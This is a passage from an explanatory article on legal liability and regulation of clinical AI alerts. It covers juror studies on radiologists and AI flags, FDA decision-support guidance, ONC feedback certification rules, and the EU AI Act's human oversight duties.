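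Bernstein thinks many people assume AI is always right, and that learning otherwise makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That sympathy may be misplaced here, because if half the scans the AI flags show a real abnormality, a flag is a strong reason to look again. Telling people the error rate may have mainly reminded them that AI makes mistakes.

The result still gives hospitals a reason to measure how often their alerts are right. A clinician sued for dismissing a sepsis alert would benefit from showing that three in four such alerts are false, but can't do so if nobody has counted. The figure would have to come from the clinician's own hospital, because the same model's accuracy varies so much between hospitals. It could also hurt the defense if it showed that the alert was usually right.

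How the clinician reached the decision can also affect whether jurors blame them. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, again involving a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). Reading every scan twice takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. For sepsis alerts, the closest equivalent would be to examine the patient again after the alert and record the reason for overriding it.

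### Liability for following a wrong alert

Bernstein's jurors never judged a clinician who followed a false alarm, because the patient had the condition in every case. Legal researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich came closer when they asked 2,000 US adults to judge physicians who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or nonstandard treatment. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, the researchers concluded that physicians who follow an AI's advice to depart from standard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

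If real juries behave like the participants in these studies, clinicians will have a reason to follow alerts they don't believe. For a sepsis alert, that could mean giving antibiotics to patients who don't need them. Accepting an alert would also be a weaker sign that the clinician agreed with it, and so a less reliable label for retraining a model. But the participants only read short case descriptions instead of sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, and both of Bernstein's studies concerned images that a radiologist can look at again. A jury might be more or less forgiving of a nurse or physician who dismisses one of many alerts on a busy shift than of a radiologist.

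### US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), is not legally binding, but it explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts software meeting four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

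Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can meet all four conditions for the exemption. So can a warning about low potassium in a patient prescribed digoxin, the kind of rule that misfired in the study of "cranky" override comments. Software that analyzes a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert a clinician is a device, as is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. For urgent alerts, the agency therefore agrees with Toro-Tobon and colleagues that a clinician's review is not a sufficient safeguard, but the exemption for less urgent software depends on that review.

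Critics said the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can qualify, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

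A hospital can therefore correct, narrow or switch off an exempt drug-interaction rule without asking the FDA. The maintainers who added carvedilol to the list of beta blockers could do so immediately. A hospital using a regulated sepsis model can normally adjust the settings the manufacturer provides, such as the alert threshold, but the manufacturer is mainly responsible for changes to the model itself, which may need the FDA's agreement.

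US law lets the FDA agree to some of these changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer specifies what it intends to change, how it will test each change, and what the risks are. It can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover recalibration with a hospital's own data, but it would not let the hospital make other changes to the model. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the risk scores in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated, so the limit on what a hospital may change is less clear in practice.

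### US rules on feedback

Electronic health records have separate rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must be able to export users' feedback on alerts in machine-readable form. Each entry must include the alert, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. The software must also let designated staff choose which evidence-based alerts to activate, so a hospital can decide which of them its clinicians see.

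ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that the feedback requirement applies to "evidence-based" decision support, which ONC distinguishes from predictive models. Certification therefore requires a feedback function for a drug-interaction rule but not for a machine-learning sepsis score. The requirement covers only the clinicians' half of bidirectional feedback, since it doesn't oblige anyone to read or reply to what they submit.

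ONC's final HTI-5 rule, published in late October 2026, takes effect on December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule keeps the feedback requirement, but developers will no longer have to provide "source attributes" (details of how a model was designed and tested) or meet the certification requirements for managing a predictive model's risks.

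ONC aims to reduce developers' costs and free them to innovate. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the repeal leaves them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), and ONC has said it may return to the subject in a later rule. For now, a hospital that wants details of a model's training data and testing will have to ask for them in its contract, where it could also ask for a feedback function for predictive models. The repeal does not prevent a hospital from changing its alerts, but without those details its staff will find it harder to judge which changes are safe.

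### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to dealing with Hart's problem. For "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices, Article 14 requires developers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, support and authority. A hospital would have trouble showing that its nurses had that authority if it told them they could override an alert but punished them for departing from the protocol.

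These duties do not yet apply because amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July 2026. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives a date of August 2, 2028, a year later than before. Most hospital sepsis models would probably fall under the 2028 date.

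Once the rules apply, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system will take on the developer's legal duties for it. Changes that the developer planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial, which is similar to how the FDA's change plans work. A hospital that adjusts a threshold within the range the developer allows shouldn't take on those duties. But if it retrains the model on its own patients' data without the developer's involvement, it could become answerable for the model as well as for the care.
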